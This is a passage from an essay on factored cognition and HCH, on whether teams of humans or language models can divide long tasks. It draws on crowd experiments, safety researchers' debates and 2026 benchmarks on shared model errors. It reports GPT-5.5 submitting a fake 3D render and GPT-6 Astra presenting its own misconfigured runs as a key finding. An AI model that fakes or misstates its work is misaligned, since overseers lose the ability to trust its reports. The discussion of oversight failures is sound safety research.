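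Voting is a good remedy for this kind of error. If three people decide independently whether to keep a fact and the majority wins, the fact's chance of surviving each step rises from 90% to 97.2%, and the chance of keeping all six facts through three steps rises from 15% to 60%. With five voters, the chance of keeping all six is 86%. Language models have completed very long tasks without an error by voting on each step.

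Voting can't supply a fact that none of the voters has seen, and it can make matters worse. Suppose each person who reads only the report about Citopper's job has a 30% chance of keeping it, perhaps because some people keep anything that looks odd. A majority of three would keep it 22% of the time, and a majority of nine only 10% of the time. Adding voters makes the group more likely to reach the conclusion that most people would draw from that report alone, which here is wrong.

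The mathematics of INDEX leads to the same conclusion. Roughgarden notes that if a method is right 51% of the time, the majority answer from 10,000 independent attempts is right more than 90% of the time. Suppose Alice could achieve 51% for every list and every question with a message a hundred-thousandth as long as her list. Then 10,000 such messages would give Bob the right answer more than 90% of the time and total only a tenth of the list's length. But the proof for random lists shows that with messages of that total length, he must be wrong at least an eighth of the time. So a message a hundred-thousandth as long as the list can't reliably beat a coin toss by even one percentage point.

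This suggests that researchers could find out why a crowd is failing by adding voters while keeping the slices the same. If the results keep improving, the workers were probably making random mistakes. If the group becomes increasingly confident in a wrong answer, either the slice is missing something or the instructions are misleading everyone in the same way. Giving some voters the missing report would distinguish these two explanations.

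### Blaming the task, the worker or the combiner

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, separate the sources of error in a team of language models that divides up a long text. Each worker model reads one chunk and writes notes, and a manager model combines the notes. The team's score, as a share of the ideal score, is the product of three ratios:

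ρ(system) = ρ(task) × ρ(combiner) × ρ(worker)

The task ratio is the score the best possible combiner would get from perfect notes, divided by the ideal score. The combiner ratio is the actual combiner's score on perfect notes, divided by the best possible combiner's score on them. The worker ratio is the actual combiner's score on the workers' real notes, divided by its score on perfect notes. If the ratios are 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8, the team gets 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 43%, of the ideal score. Perfect workers would raise that to 54%, and also having the best possible combiner would raise it to 60%. Any further improvement would require dividing the task differently or using different notes.

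Short messages can sometimes replace a view of the whole if workers get better instructions. Suppose the task is to find the second-smallest number in a list, and one worker has 3, 8 and 20 while another has 5, 9 and 11. If each worker reports the second-smallest number in their own chunk, the combiner gets 8 and 9, and the right answer, 5, is lost. If each worker reports the two smallest numbers, the combiner gets 3, 8, 5 and 9 and can find it. In Xu and colleagues' system, a planner model generated this change from the wording of the task, without reading the list. To do so, it had to account for how the parts would fit together.

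On number-finding tasks like this with 128,000 tokens of text, GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, was right 11% of the time when it read the whole list and 55% of the time when copies of it read chunks of 4,000 tokens. The larger GPT-4o was right 33% of the time with the whole list. So dividing the work can help a lot when a model handles long inputs poorly, although newer models may handle them better.

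Dividing the work lowered accuracy when the task was to identify a character whose name was missing from a long script. Llama 3.1 70B got 18% right with the whole script, 17% with chunks of 64,000 tokens, and 4% with chunks of 1,000. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to clues being spread across the script. That is plausible, but the model did so badly even with the whole script that we can infer little about how a more capable reader would do.

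They also prove that for long enough texts, a team of weaker models will beat a stronger model that reads everything. They assume that the strong model's losses grow faster than the length of the text, while the team's losses grow no faster than the length. The assumption about the team is reasonable for finding the second-smallest number but doubtful for something like the terrorist plot, where the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of reports.

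Another problem is that Xu and colleagues define perfect notes as the best notes that fit the required format and length. With hindsight, the best note on the report about Citopper's job is one line about his stock exchange ID. By that standard the task divides perfectly well, and under the framework the fault lies with the worker who left the line out, even though the worker had no way of knowing that it mattered. This would count as a fault in how the task was divided only if perfect notes meant the best notes someone could write after reading that report alone.

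## Does factored cognition escape the limits that crowds and organisations meet?

Both sides of this argument accept that crowds and companies often divide thinking badly. They disagree about why, and so about whether a tree of helpers would do better if the helpers shared one person's goals and cost nothing to add.

### The case from offices and bureaucracies

John Wentworth argued against factored cognition in 2022, in what he called an uncharitable rant. He warned that it expressed his intuitions, which are harsher than his considered judgement.

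Wentworth describes HCH as an infinite bureaucracy. He thinks organisations fail because they have too little coordination and too few good interfaces. A good interface splits a problem so that the people working on one side need to know very little about the other. Production lines have good interfaces, but it's hard to find one for a problem that nobody has split before, and anyone who could do it reliably would make a lot of money. HCH's defenders say that office politics ruins real bureaucracies, while everyone in HCH is only trying to help. Wentworth replies that most real bureaucrats are decent people who are trying to help too.

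Wentworth's main example is a business owner who hires a lawyer to draft a contract. Suppose the owner hopes to sell the business in two years. She doesn't mention this, because she doesn't know that some contracts can't pass to a buyer, and the lawyer has no reason to ask. Wentworth expects that an owner who was also an expert in contracts would usually get a better one. He says the same of product designers who can write code, and points out that businesses have long had strong financial reasons to close this gap.

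The example is a weaker objection to a tree of AI helpers. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, describes AI agents as having a breadth of knowledge beyond any person's. If every copy of a model has learned contract law, the copy that is told about the sale can spot the problem itself. The copies differ in what each has read during the job, as in the terrorist plot.

One commenter objected that groups achieve things individuals can't, and that nearly all start-ups sold for over $100 million have more than 100 employees. Wentworth answered that success leads companies to hire, and that Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. A group of 100 people can also put in 100 times the hours of one person, but factored cognition depends on whether they can succeed without anyone doing a large part of the thinking. Companies tend to take on work they can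 divide, so we can learn little from their successes about the work they avoid.

### Is one indivisible problem enough?

Wentworth accepts that many problems can be divided, but he argues that a plan to make AI safe by dividing problems could be ruined by a single important one that humans can't split without missing something crucial. If a plan depended on 200 sub-problems and each had an independent 99% chance of splitting well, they would all split well only 13% of the time.

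This is too pessimistic in one respect. A helper who can solve a problem in the time allowed doesn't need to split it, so the dangerous problems are the ones that can't be split and are too big for one helper. It also matters whether the helpers notice when they have failed. One defender of HCH expects that a careful group of people at its nodes would often admit that they couldn't answer, and perhaps suggest what to try next. That would make the tree less useful, but it's much safer than a confident wrong answer. The librarian's helpers, however, didn't know that anything was missing.

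### Knowledge that has to sit in one head

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, bases a similar objection on his years in engineering teams. He agrees that ten people can design a better device than any one of them could alone. In his experience, they do this by constantly explaining things to each other until their understanding of the job overlaps heavily. They need to because abstractions leak, meaning that details an interface was supposed to hide turn out to matter on the other side.

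At his last job, Byrnes would sketch the algorithms for a project and also study the specifications of its lasers and chips, although he wasn't the best person at each task. The best solution to a laser problem was sometimes a different algorithm, and a chip problem sometimes went away when somebody realised that the customer didn't quite need what the team had thought. A laser specialist given a self-contained question about the laser would probably have proposed a better laser. Byrnes thinks the project would collapse if its ten people were replaced by 100 who each spent a tenth of the time on it.

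Byrnes's other objection comes from his view of the brain, in which a person's understanding is a huge number of small routines that stay inactive until something relevant comes up. Someone can rely on the imperfect rule that a program will run the same way on Windows and on a Mac, because other routines are ready to interrupt when a file path comes up. Similarly, in a good meeting, you sit quietly until a colleague suggests something you tried last week, and then you tell them it failed. In factored cognition, Byrnes says, you present your report and leave the room, so you aren't there when your knowledge becomes relevant.

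A tree can partly make up for this by calling the helper back or having a fresh copy reread the report, but somebody still has to think of doing so. In a meeting, the person who knows about the failed attempt is also the one who notices that it matters.

Rafael Harth, who has written a series of essays on factored cognition, suggests a way to tell when this kind of trouble is likely. A good sub-problem, he says, has a short answer, counting only what the larger problem needs. A chess player who asks how good a move is may need only the word "terrible", however long it took to find out. An hour of thinking about the position in general could produce dozens of ideas that nobody can sum up briefly. Harth adds that people often can't divide a topic well until they have thought about it a lot, which is a problem for factored cognition because each worker thinks only for a short time.

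### Would shared goals solve the problem?

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, thinks Wentworth is too quick to draw conclusions about HCH from human institutions. People in institutions have different interests, even if most of them consciously want to help, whereas the helpers in HCH are copies of one person.

Dai argues from economics. Theories of why firms exist and why monopolies do harm assume that people want different things. Without that assumption, most of the inefficiency disappears from the models, and it is hard to explain why large firms exist when everyone could work as an independent contractor.

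Wentworth read some of the same research and drew a different lesson. He thinks a major limit on firms is credit assignment, which means working out whose contribution made the result better or worse. Even people with identical goals need to know which work was good, although economists usually treat credit assignment as a matter of incentives, because people exaggerate their own part. Likewise, prices would be useful to people who shared every goal, because they carry information about what things cost and how much others need them.

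Another participant supported this with a story from a group house early in the Covid pandemic. The housemates had been spending hours each week negotiating what everyone could do. Then they agreed that anyone could do anything if they paid $1 per microcovid, a one-in-a-million chance of catching the disease. This saved them most of the negotiating, even though they trusted each other to report honestly. They had needed an easy way to find out whether an outing was worth the risk to everyone else.

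Dai accepted that prices help honest people, but added that selfish people also distort them, which makes some worthwhile trades fall through. Shared goals would remove that loss. Wentworth replied that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people where hardly anyone was gaming the system, and they still had plenty of coordination problems.

The crowd experiments support Wentworth here, but only for some kinds of failure. No worker stood to gain from hiding that Devon Citopper was Joed Shearper. The volunteers in Relay all wanted the same answer. Shared goals would probably have prevented explanations like "goode", but they wouldn't have revealed the alias.

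### What unlimited labour can buy

Dai also replies that institutions have to economise on people, and that coordination might no longer be scarce if coordinators cost nothing. Wentworth answers that if extra coordinators helped much, firms would already spend a large share of their budgets on them. But he acknowledges that managers may hire too few coordinators because they don't want rivals for influence, and that the best coordinators are very expensive.

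The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah points out that after 100 rounds of iterated amplification in which each agent can ask two sub-questions, the result approximates a bureaucracy of 2¹⁰⁰ agents, or about 10³⁰. He thinks an organisation this big could use strategies that no human organisation can. Wentworth replies that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that anyone who expects this to reverse at enormous sizes needs to explain why.

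Exhaustive search is one possible explanation. Ajeya Cotra, who also works on AI safety, gives the example of choosing where to buy a house. There may be hundreds of suitable cities, each with dozens of neighbourhoods, and each neighbourhood has dozens of features to consider. With enough clones, Cotra could have one check each feature. Others would combine the reports on each neighbourhood, and others would compare neighbourhoods in pairs until one was left. Similarly, HCH could show every pair of intelligence reports to somebody, however many pairs there were.

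Free labour would therefore remove a limit that the crowd hit, but somebody would have to sort through what the helpers found. In a set of 150 reports, there are 11,175 pairs to compare. If helpers saw a false connection, like the one with the Dutch passports, in 1% of those pairs, they would report about 112 false connections alongside the few real ones. More helpers could investigate each reported connection, but they would need to know enough about the case to tell which were real.

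Wentworth thinks no amount of labour solves this last problem. If you can't tell a real expert from an impressive fraud, you probably can't tell who would be able to. And if the person at the top words the question badly, nobody below knows what they meant. He notes that software developers often build the wrong thing even when the boss has explained the whole problem without dividing it.

The defender who expected HCH to admit its limits replied that Wentworth had mostly shown HCH to be inefficient, and that inefficiency doesn't matter in an idealised tree. On this view, HCH could spend more than 99% of its effort on avoiding mistakes. The person at the top could pass the question unchanged to many teams, who would try different approaches and criticise each other's work, as scientists do. Helpers who were unsure what a question meant could follow a pointer back to the question above it.

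This would address the librarian's mistake, because the copy with the budget could check what its task was for and see that the question was about Sundays. But it would give up much of what made factored cognition distinctive, because a helper who keeps checking what a task is for doesn't have a self-contained task. A helper with only 15 minutes may also have little time left to do the task after checking.

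Wentworth also objected that defenders answer each problem by saying that the humans in HCH can handle it, which implies a long unwritten list of things those humans have to get right. They can't learn the list by watching HCH at work, because someone who doesn't know which question is missing won't notice that it is. The defender agreed that the list exists, but said it was the reason to put capable people in the system, since researchers who could write it down would hardly need them. Wentworth admitted that the same problem affects anyone's own reasoning.

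The defender was less confident about iterated amplification, where such elaborate structures take too much work. Training reduces that work, since the team doesn't have to repeat it once a model has learned to imitate the team's answers. But the model needs enough examples of careful teamwork to learn from, and people have to produce them. The argument from unlimited labour therefore supports HCH, which nobody can run, much better than it supports anything developers could train.

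### Messages that win because they persuade

Wentworth's main answer to Dai's point about shared goals is that the units of HCH imitate humans and so inherit human habits. People tend to play down evidence against their own answers and to blame others when something goes wrong, often without meaning to. Shah hopes that training can produce a unit that tries to do its task without the other desires of the people it learned from, though he considers this the hard part.

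Wentworth thinks the tree could go wrong even if everyone in it were sincere. Suppose a helper far down ignores its question and instead argues passionately that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the helper above is convinced, it passes the message up a level. In an exponentially large tree, even very rare messages like this will appear many times and compete with each other. The one that reaches the top may be the most persuasive of a vast number, whether or not it's true.

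A simple model shows how much depends on the helpers' judgement. Suppose each helper receives answers from two others and passes on one of them, and one in 1,000 of the answers at the bottom is persuasive but wrong. If f is the share of such answers at one level, and w is the chance that one of them beats a sound answer, the share at the next level up is

f² + 2f(1 − f)w

When f is small, this is about 2wf, so the share grows if w is above one half and shrinks if it is below.

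| Chance that the wrong answer beats a sound one | Chance that it comes out on top after 10 levels | After 30 levels |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.01% | almost 0% |
| 60% | 0.6% | 20% |
| 100% | 64% | almost 100% |

A tree of helpers can filter out mistakes that they usually catch, but it amplifies mistakes that they usually accept. Helpers who are right on average don't protect the tree much, because a few unusually convincing errors can get through even if they reject most errors. Shah expects less politics among identical helpers, but they may make this problem worse, because an argument that fools one copy is likely to fool the rest. Anthropic also warns that harmless quirks in individual agents might compound into bad outcomes for a group.

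The crowd experiments offer only a little evidence about this. In the 2018 test of CrowdIA, workers may have favoured North Bergen over the stock exchange partly because the explosives there made the case for it vivid. But most mistakes in the later experiment survived because nobody checked them, not because workers preferred them to a better answer. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020), the report on Ought's experiment, mentions a study in which people passed on strategies for using a tool. Passing on a theory of why the tool worked could make the next person do worse, perhaps because that person experimented less.

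Experiments might also be the best protection. Another commenter suggested giving the humans of HCH a laboratory where they could test many of their sub-answers. Wentworth said he would be a lot more optimistic about that, since a persuasive message would then also have to agree with the facts. Shah accepts that selection could become a major problem, but he doesn't think there is good real-world evidence that it is enough to make teams of agents useless.

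### Missing context or bad incentives?

Dai's two remedies work on some of these problems and leave others alone.

| Problem | Cause | Would shared goals fix it? | Would free labour fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People claim credit they don't deserve | Incentives | Yes, apart from unconscious habits | Only if somebody can check their work |
| The owner and the lawyer don't know what to tell each other | Missing context | No | Partly, if helpers ask many more questions |
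| The best fix for a laser is a new algorithm | Missing context | No | Only if some helper looks at both |
| Nobody can tell experts from frauds | Missing context | Only if the frauds are deliberate | Probably not |
| Persuasive errors rise through the tree | Selection, which missing context makes worse | No | It adds checkers, but also more errors to choose from |

Most of Wentworth's case is about missing context, which Dai's point about incentives doesn't address, even if Dai is right about firms. The argument from free labour addresses more of the case.

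### A crowd with a manual

William Saunders, who has also worked on AI safety, thinks people misjudge HCH because they picture the wrong kind of worker. He describes three ways it could operate:

- Mechanical Turk: Bob, a worker hired online, reads a question, thinks briefly, and asks other workers sub-questions or answers it himself.
- Lookup table: Alice leads a team of safety researchers who write down 100 million possible questions. For each one, they specify the sub-questions to ask and simple code for combining the answers. The "human" in HCH is then just a call to this table.
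- Overseer's manual: Alice's team writes a manual on how to divide questions safely. Bob studies it and follows it, and the team monitors his work. He is needed only because the full table would be too long to write.

Saunders is concerned about safety. When Bob works alone, the argument for trusting HCH is that he means well, thinks like a human and sends messages that others can read. Saunders doubts this is enough as the system grows, because Bob could accidentally hand control to an unsafe process. With a table or a manual, safety also depends on what Alice's team has worked out and tested beforehand.

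The distinction also matters for competence. Cascade was already something like a small lookup table, with three kinds of task and a fixed rule for combining the answers. A manual for intelligence work could include the question about second names that would have uncovered Devon Citopper, but somebody would have to think of aliases when writing it. One commenter objected that the stronger versions bring back a problem HCH was meant to avoid, since researchers would have to foresee every important mistake. Saunders replied that Bob can still cope with small surprises, such as a typing error in a question, and that the team can keep adding checks, but he accepted that the team needs some way to correct any reasoning that goes wrong.

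Shah argues that such preparation is cheaper for models than for people. Training thousands of people to follow an elaborate procedure costs thousands of times as much as training one, whereas developers can train one model and copy it. Wentworth accepts this argument but says that if HCH depends on preparation, the proposals should give it much more prominence and researchers should prioritise testing it on people.

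Some evidence from programming is encouraging. Software researchers compared microtask programming with ordinary programming and found that a team seven times as large worked 5.76 times as fast, with no significant difference in code quality. Individual developers were less productive by a factor of 1.3, but new ones got started 3.7 times as quickly. The researchers didn't examine how much design work preparing the microtasks takes, and Alice's team would have to do that work.

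Goldhaber and Evans call the similarity between factored cognition and crowdsourcing superficial, though they consider crowdsourcing a useful source of evidence. They point out that in most real collaborations everyone knows the team's goal, whereas a helper in a tree might work on part of a physics problem without knowing that it is about physics. This difference makes factored cognition harder than crowd work, since the workers investigating the terrorist plot at least knew the goal.

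### What the tree has to achieve

Christiano has described HCH as the best way he knew to specify a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely, though he said it had plenty of problems. He says one can think of HCH as a human thinking for a long time if all goes well, but he doesn't claim to know that it will.

Shah sets a somewhat different standard. He uses the comparison with long thinking to make the idea plausible, and says the safety argument needs only a large team of non-expert copies to be as capable as an expert. In Cotra's even narrower version, the team has to be able to judge an AI system's proposed action by splitting the question into manageable parts. A tree that couldn't write a good novel might still do this, so some of Wentworth's indivisible problems may not matter. But a safety plan also has to compete with less careful methods. If dividing the work makes a system much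 less capable, developers will be tempted to build it some other way.

These standards affect how much a failed experiment proves. Before anyone had played Relay, Shah guessed that one of its problems would take players more than 50 times as long as it would take him, or over 250 hours spread over 1,500 turns. He also thought somebody might ignore the notes and solve an easier problem alone, and a player later told Wentworth that this had happened. Shah could therefore accept Relay's poor results without changing his mind about factored cognition. He has also said that Ought chose tasks where success would have supported a case for safety, rather than tasks where failure would have refuted factored cognition.

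That is a fair defence of Ought, but if it holds, experiments with small groups can do little to test the hypothesis, because failure at hard problems would not count against it. Shah's argument about preparation is easier to test. If it is right, people with a well-designed procedure and time to practise it should do much better than the Relay players did.

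## Which weaknesses of crowd workers do language models share?

Anyone building a tree of helpers today would use language models as the workers. Crowd results are a good guide to such a tree only where models fail for the same reasons people do. Models don't get bored and can read far more at once than a crowd worker will, so they may avoid some of the crowd's failures. But different models often make the same mistakes, which limits how much a second model's opinion can help.

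### Cascade with GPT-3.5 as the crowd

In *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows*, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues rebuilt Cascade using GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, instead of crowd workers, but they soon had to change the workflow.

When GPT-3.5 received eight items at a time, as crowd workers had in the original study, it tried to categorise several at once, so the researchers gave it one item at a time. The model therefore saw even less than a crowd worker, who could glance at the other seven items.

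Its categories were also too broad at first. Describing the desired categories in the prompt didn't help, so the researchers wrote a program to delete any category whose name contained "and", "or", a comma or a slash.

Another problem was that GPT-3.5 suggested much the same categories each time, whereas different people think of different ones. To get more variety, the researchers had to word the parallel prompts differently and have the model suggest categories for every item instead of starting with a sample.

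They compared the result with a taxonomy that GPT-3.5 produced from a single prompt containing the whole list. The three lists had 67, 80 and 100 nouns.

| | Single prompt | Cascade with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Categories, by list | 2, 8, 4 | 21, 24, 19 |
| Levels in the taxonomy, by list | 1, 1, 1 | 3, 4, 3 |
| Missing or wrong placements, all lists | 11 | 11 |
| Average calls to the model | 1 | About 18,900 |
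| Average time | 24 seconds | 44 minutes |

Of 129 taxonomies made with the single prompt, including some where the prompt set the number of categories, 108 left out at least one item. The taxonomies also contained 51 items in total that weren't on the lists. Neither mistake can happen in Cascade, because a program keeps the list and the model only judges the items.

GPT-3.5 had the full list of nouns, so a partial view can't explain these omissions. Dividing the work helped here because the model was unreliable even with a short list. But whether 21 categories are better than two for 67 kinds of room is partly a matter of taste. A list of simple nouns also has few of the dependencies between parts that make work hard to divide.

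For *LLMs as Workers in Human-Computational Algorithms?* (2023), Wu and colleagues had students rebuild six crowd workflows with language models. Three of the students' versions used a method for shortening text in which some workers find wordy passages, others fix them, and others check the fixes. According to Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, students who compared the results with those of a single prompt had mixed preferences. *Are Large Language Models the future crowd workers of Linguistics?* (2025) reports that the replications' success varied a lot with the complexity of the task. The students' skill at writing prompts may explain some of this variation. Wu and colleagues found that models tended to need more explicit instructions than crowd workers.

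### How much a model can read at once

The tips from Quora that Cascade's crowd had organised didn't fit in GPT-3.5's context window, but windows now reach a million tokens. The 15 reports on the terrorist plot come to roughly 8,000 tokens, at about four tokens for every three words, and 150 such reports would come to 80,000. A current model can therefore read the whole case at once, although it may not use all of it well.

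*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on texts from 8,000 to a million tokens long. On average, a model's score for all lengths up to a million tokens was 24% lower than its score for lengths up to 128,000. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped only 8.5%, while one version of GLM-4.7 dropped 60.5%. Huang and colleagues cut the middle out of texts that didn't fit in a model's context window, so the average drop partly reflects small windows.

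The losses depended on the task. With the longest texts included, GPT-5.2 still scored 98 out of 100 at learning from examples, but its score for retrieving information fell from 88 to 47.

*LEAPS* (2026) found that as inputs grew to 128,000 tokens, models' recall held fairly steady but their state tracking declined. In state tracking, a model that misses one step gets the wrong result. On some tests, performance fell by as much as 80% between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens. This is encouraging for factored cognition because it suggests that a task that overloads one reader may be quite easy to split. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues proved that workers can divide state tracking using short messages.

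Models' performance on long texts depends on the difficulty of the task as well as the length. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.6 and other models on tasks with about 128,000 tokens of text or more. Several did well on the basic versions, but all did much worse as the tasks became harder.

Models also have trouble adding up what they have read. In *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026), GPT-5.4's performance on questions about totals across a long document began to fall at around 40,000 tokens. Beyond that length, a smaller model trained to divide the document among agents did equally well. *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (2026) found that models reasoned better from totals computed by a program than from the full records. Both results suggest that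 even a model with a large context window should leave some of the counting to other agents or a program.

Even so, seeing more at once usually helps. *EdgeBench* (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 42 tasks for 12 hours each, once with a context window of 200,000 tokens and once with a million. In both cases the model could save files and notes outside the window. With the larger window, it scored 5.8 points higher after two hours and still 4.4 points higher at the end. So with the smaller window, the model's notes didn't fully replace the original material, even though it had written them for its own use.

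*MINTEval* (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was better at both recalling single facts and combining several when it had the full text than when it had only retrieved passages or stored notes. Its lead over a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, was clear when both read the full text but fairly small when both relied on passages or notes. This is consistent with missing information limiting the result, because even a better model can't do much with a note that leaves out the answer.

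These models are all months older than the best ones now available, so the exact lengths at which performance falls are probably out of date. The best current models may handle 150 reports well. But a model given only the report on Devon Citopper's job is in the same position as the crowd worker, however large its context window.

### Mistakes that models have in common

Crowd systems rely on votes to remove mistakes, and voting works best when the voters make different mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. On average, the errors of two models had a correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Earlier research had put the figure for members of human crowds at 0.1 to 0.3.

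This makes a large difference to the value of extra forecasters. If n forecasters are equally good, with no shared bias, and each pair has an error correlation of r, their average is as accurate as the average of

n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

independent forecasters. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth 1.2 independent ones, and even a million such models would be worth only 1.3. By contrast, 30 people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth 4.4.

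The real gap between models and people may be smaller than the measured one, because the human figures come from different questions. Correlations depend heavily on the questions, since everyone who made a sensible forecast is wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens.

Models also pick the same wrong answers in multiple-choice tests. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Comparing the vote with the best model is a little unfair to voting, because nobody knows which model is best until the answers are marked, and the 98.4% includes lucky guesses. But voting clearly missed many questions that some of the models got right.

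Using models from different developers may not help much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked 15 open-weight models to judge the same claims and measured how often two of them accepted the same false one. If both models wrongly accept a share p of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share that both accept is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

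Suppose each of two models accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4% of these claims. If their errors had a correlation of 0.36, both would accept 9.8%, and with a correlation of 0.26, 8.2%.

Gorbett and colleagues found those two correlations for pairs of models from the same family and from different families, using one method of reading a model's judgement from its internal activity. In practice, pairing models from different families reduced shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, pairs from different families shared slightly more errors than pairs from the same family. More accurate models would help more. If each model in the example accepted 10% of false claims, both would accept the same false claim only 4.2% of the time, even with a correlation of 0.36.

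Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They asked each model about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the check exposed 30% to 78% of the shared errors in written answers, depending on the test. It misses errors when both models reject the true claim and accept the false one, because their answers are consistent.

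*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they were more accurate models. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this, because good models would agree on a correct answer that the key marks wrong. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding that nine leading models used as judges provide only about two votes' worth of independent information.

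The lack of variety that affected GPT-3.5 in Cascade has partly eased. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated ideas that models had generated from the scientists' own papers. Models without extended reasoning produced a narrow range of ideas, while reasoning models produced a wider one. None of the models proposed a null hypothesis, such as that two things are unconnected, unless asked. The crowd workers who linked the Dutch passports to the terrorists needed someone to raise that possibility.

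### Effort, reading and trust

There is less direct evidence on whether current models are careless, misread their material or trust earlier work too readily. Some of the most useful evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research group that gave models tasks from its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the first round, held in October, in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models each got 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning research. Each model had its own workspace and about as much context as a new employee would get, with one attempt at each task and no human help.

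Epoch graded the models' work by hand against the standard it expects of employees. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six recent models tested in the November round met the standard on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

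When a model relies on its first attempt, it looks like low effort, but the cause must be different from a crowd worker's, since models aren't paid a few cents per task. Developers can tell a model to reason for longer or to try again. In Chu and Shen's test with the long manual, more reasoning alone removed the errors.

Models also misread things. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* reports that when models from two different labs failed the same workplace task, they shared at least one identical error 71% of the time, against a baseline of 30%. Toloka attributes this to misreading company policies, but the evidence is fairly weak because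 Toloka is a vendor writing about its own tests.

Language models now seem to have less trouble following clear instructions than GPT-3.5 did. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones, and they dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right in one try. But when they gave the same model many examples of Epoch's style and asked it to design a graphic, it failed to infer an unwritten rule and crammed in too much information.

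Most of the crowd workers who investigated the terrorist plot accepted whatever they received. Earlier research on whether models do the same was inconclusive. In their survey, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found some studies in which models improved their answers by checking them, and others in which models tended to agree with their earlier output even when it was wrong.

A model may also be unable to check the work it is judging. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes how GPT-5.5 submitted a fake render of a 3D project. A judge has to open the project and inspect the geometry to catch the fake, and a model that can't reliably operate the software won't do that.

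In Hong's tests, models preferred their own output to better human work. If they also favour the work of their copies, identical helpers arranged in a tree could be even less critical of the work passed to them than a crowd of strangers would be.

| Weakness | Do current models have it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Low effort | Something similar: they often stop at a first attempt | Incidental, from Hong |
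| Misreading | Yes, at least sometimes | Single cases from Hong and colleagues, and a vendor's tests |
| Ignored instructions | Mainly when the rule is unstated or the task is open-ended | Incidental, from Hong and colleagues |
| Narrow view | Yes, with a small slice, but they can take much larger ones | Good: Huang and colleagues, *EdgeBench* and *MINTEval* |
| Trust in inherited work | Probably | Mixed results from older models, and the preference that Hong found |
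| Errors shared across workers | Yes, and probably more than crowds do | Good: Gorbett and colleagues, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* and others |

### One model with the whole job

When a divided crowd does badly, its workers might have done just as badly with the whole job. To find out, researchers need to give one worker the whole job, but the main experiment with the terrorist plot did not include this comparison. Even in the run where workers saw all the material in one slice, each did only one step and passed the result on.

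Epoch's tests allow this comparison for models. One model was responsible for each task from beginning to end, without relying on a stranger's notes. GPT-6 Astra had set the token limit itself, and the failed runs were its own. It needed no fact that only another worker knew, so dividing the work can't have caused the mistake.

This is a reason to compare a team of models with one copy of the same model working alone. Suppose a team scored 60% on Epoch's tasks, 40 points below the standard for employees. If one copy scored 65% alone, dividing the work would account for only five of those 40 points.

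*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a similar failure on a larger project. The agents again had the whole project, which was to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

Neither study is a perfect control. An agent that works for hours may fill its context window and have to continue from a summary, which is a hand-off to itself. Agents with a larger window did better in *EdgeBench*, which suggests that these hand-offs can lower scores by a few points. Epoch's models also knew only as much as a new employee about what the organisation considers important, and they couldn't ask. Some of their trouble with key findings may therefore come from not knowing enough about the goal, which a longer briefing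 could fix.

Divided work may need an integrator, and these failures could also affect a model in that role. It would have to pick out what is important from everything the others had found, and Hong's models had trouble doing this even with their own results. If a team with such an integrator failed, the cause might be the integrator's poor judgment rather than missing information.

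## Do groups of language models need one agent that sees everything?

The answer depends mostly on how closely the parts of the job are connected. Models can finish an extremely long job without a coordinator if each step needs only a few facts from the previous step. When each model has different facts about a single decision, the group usually does much worse than one model that has them all. Letting one agent see everything can fix this, but it wasn't enough in some experiments, and other remedies also work.

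### A million moves

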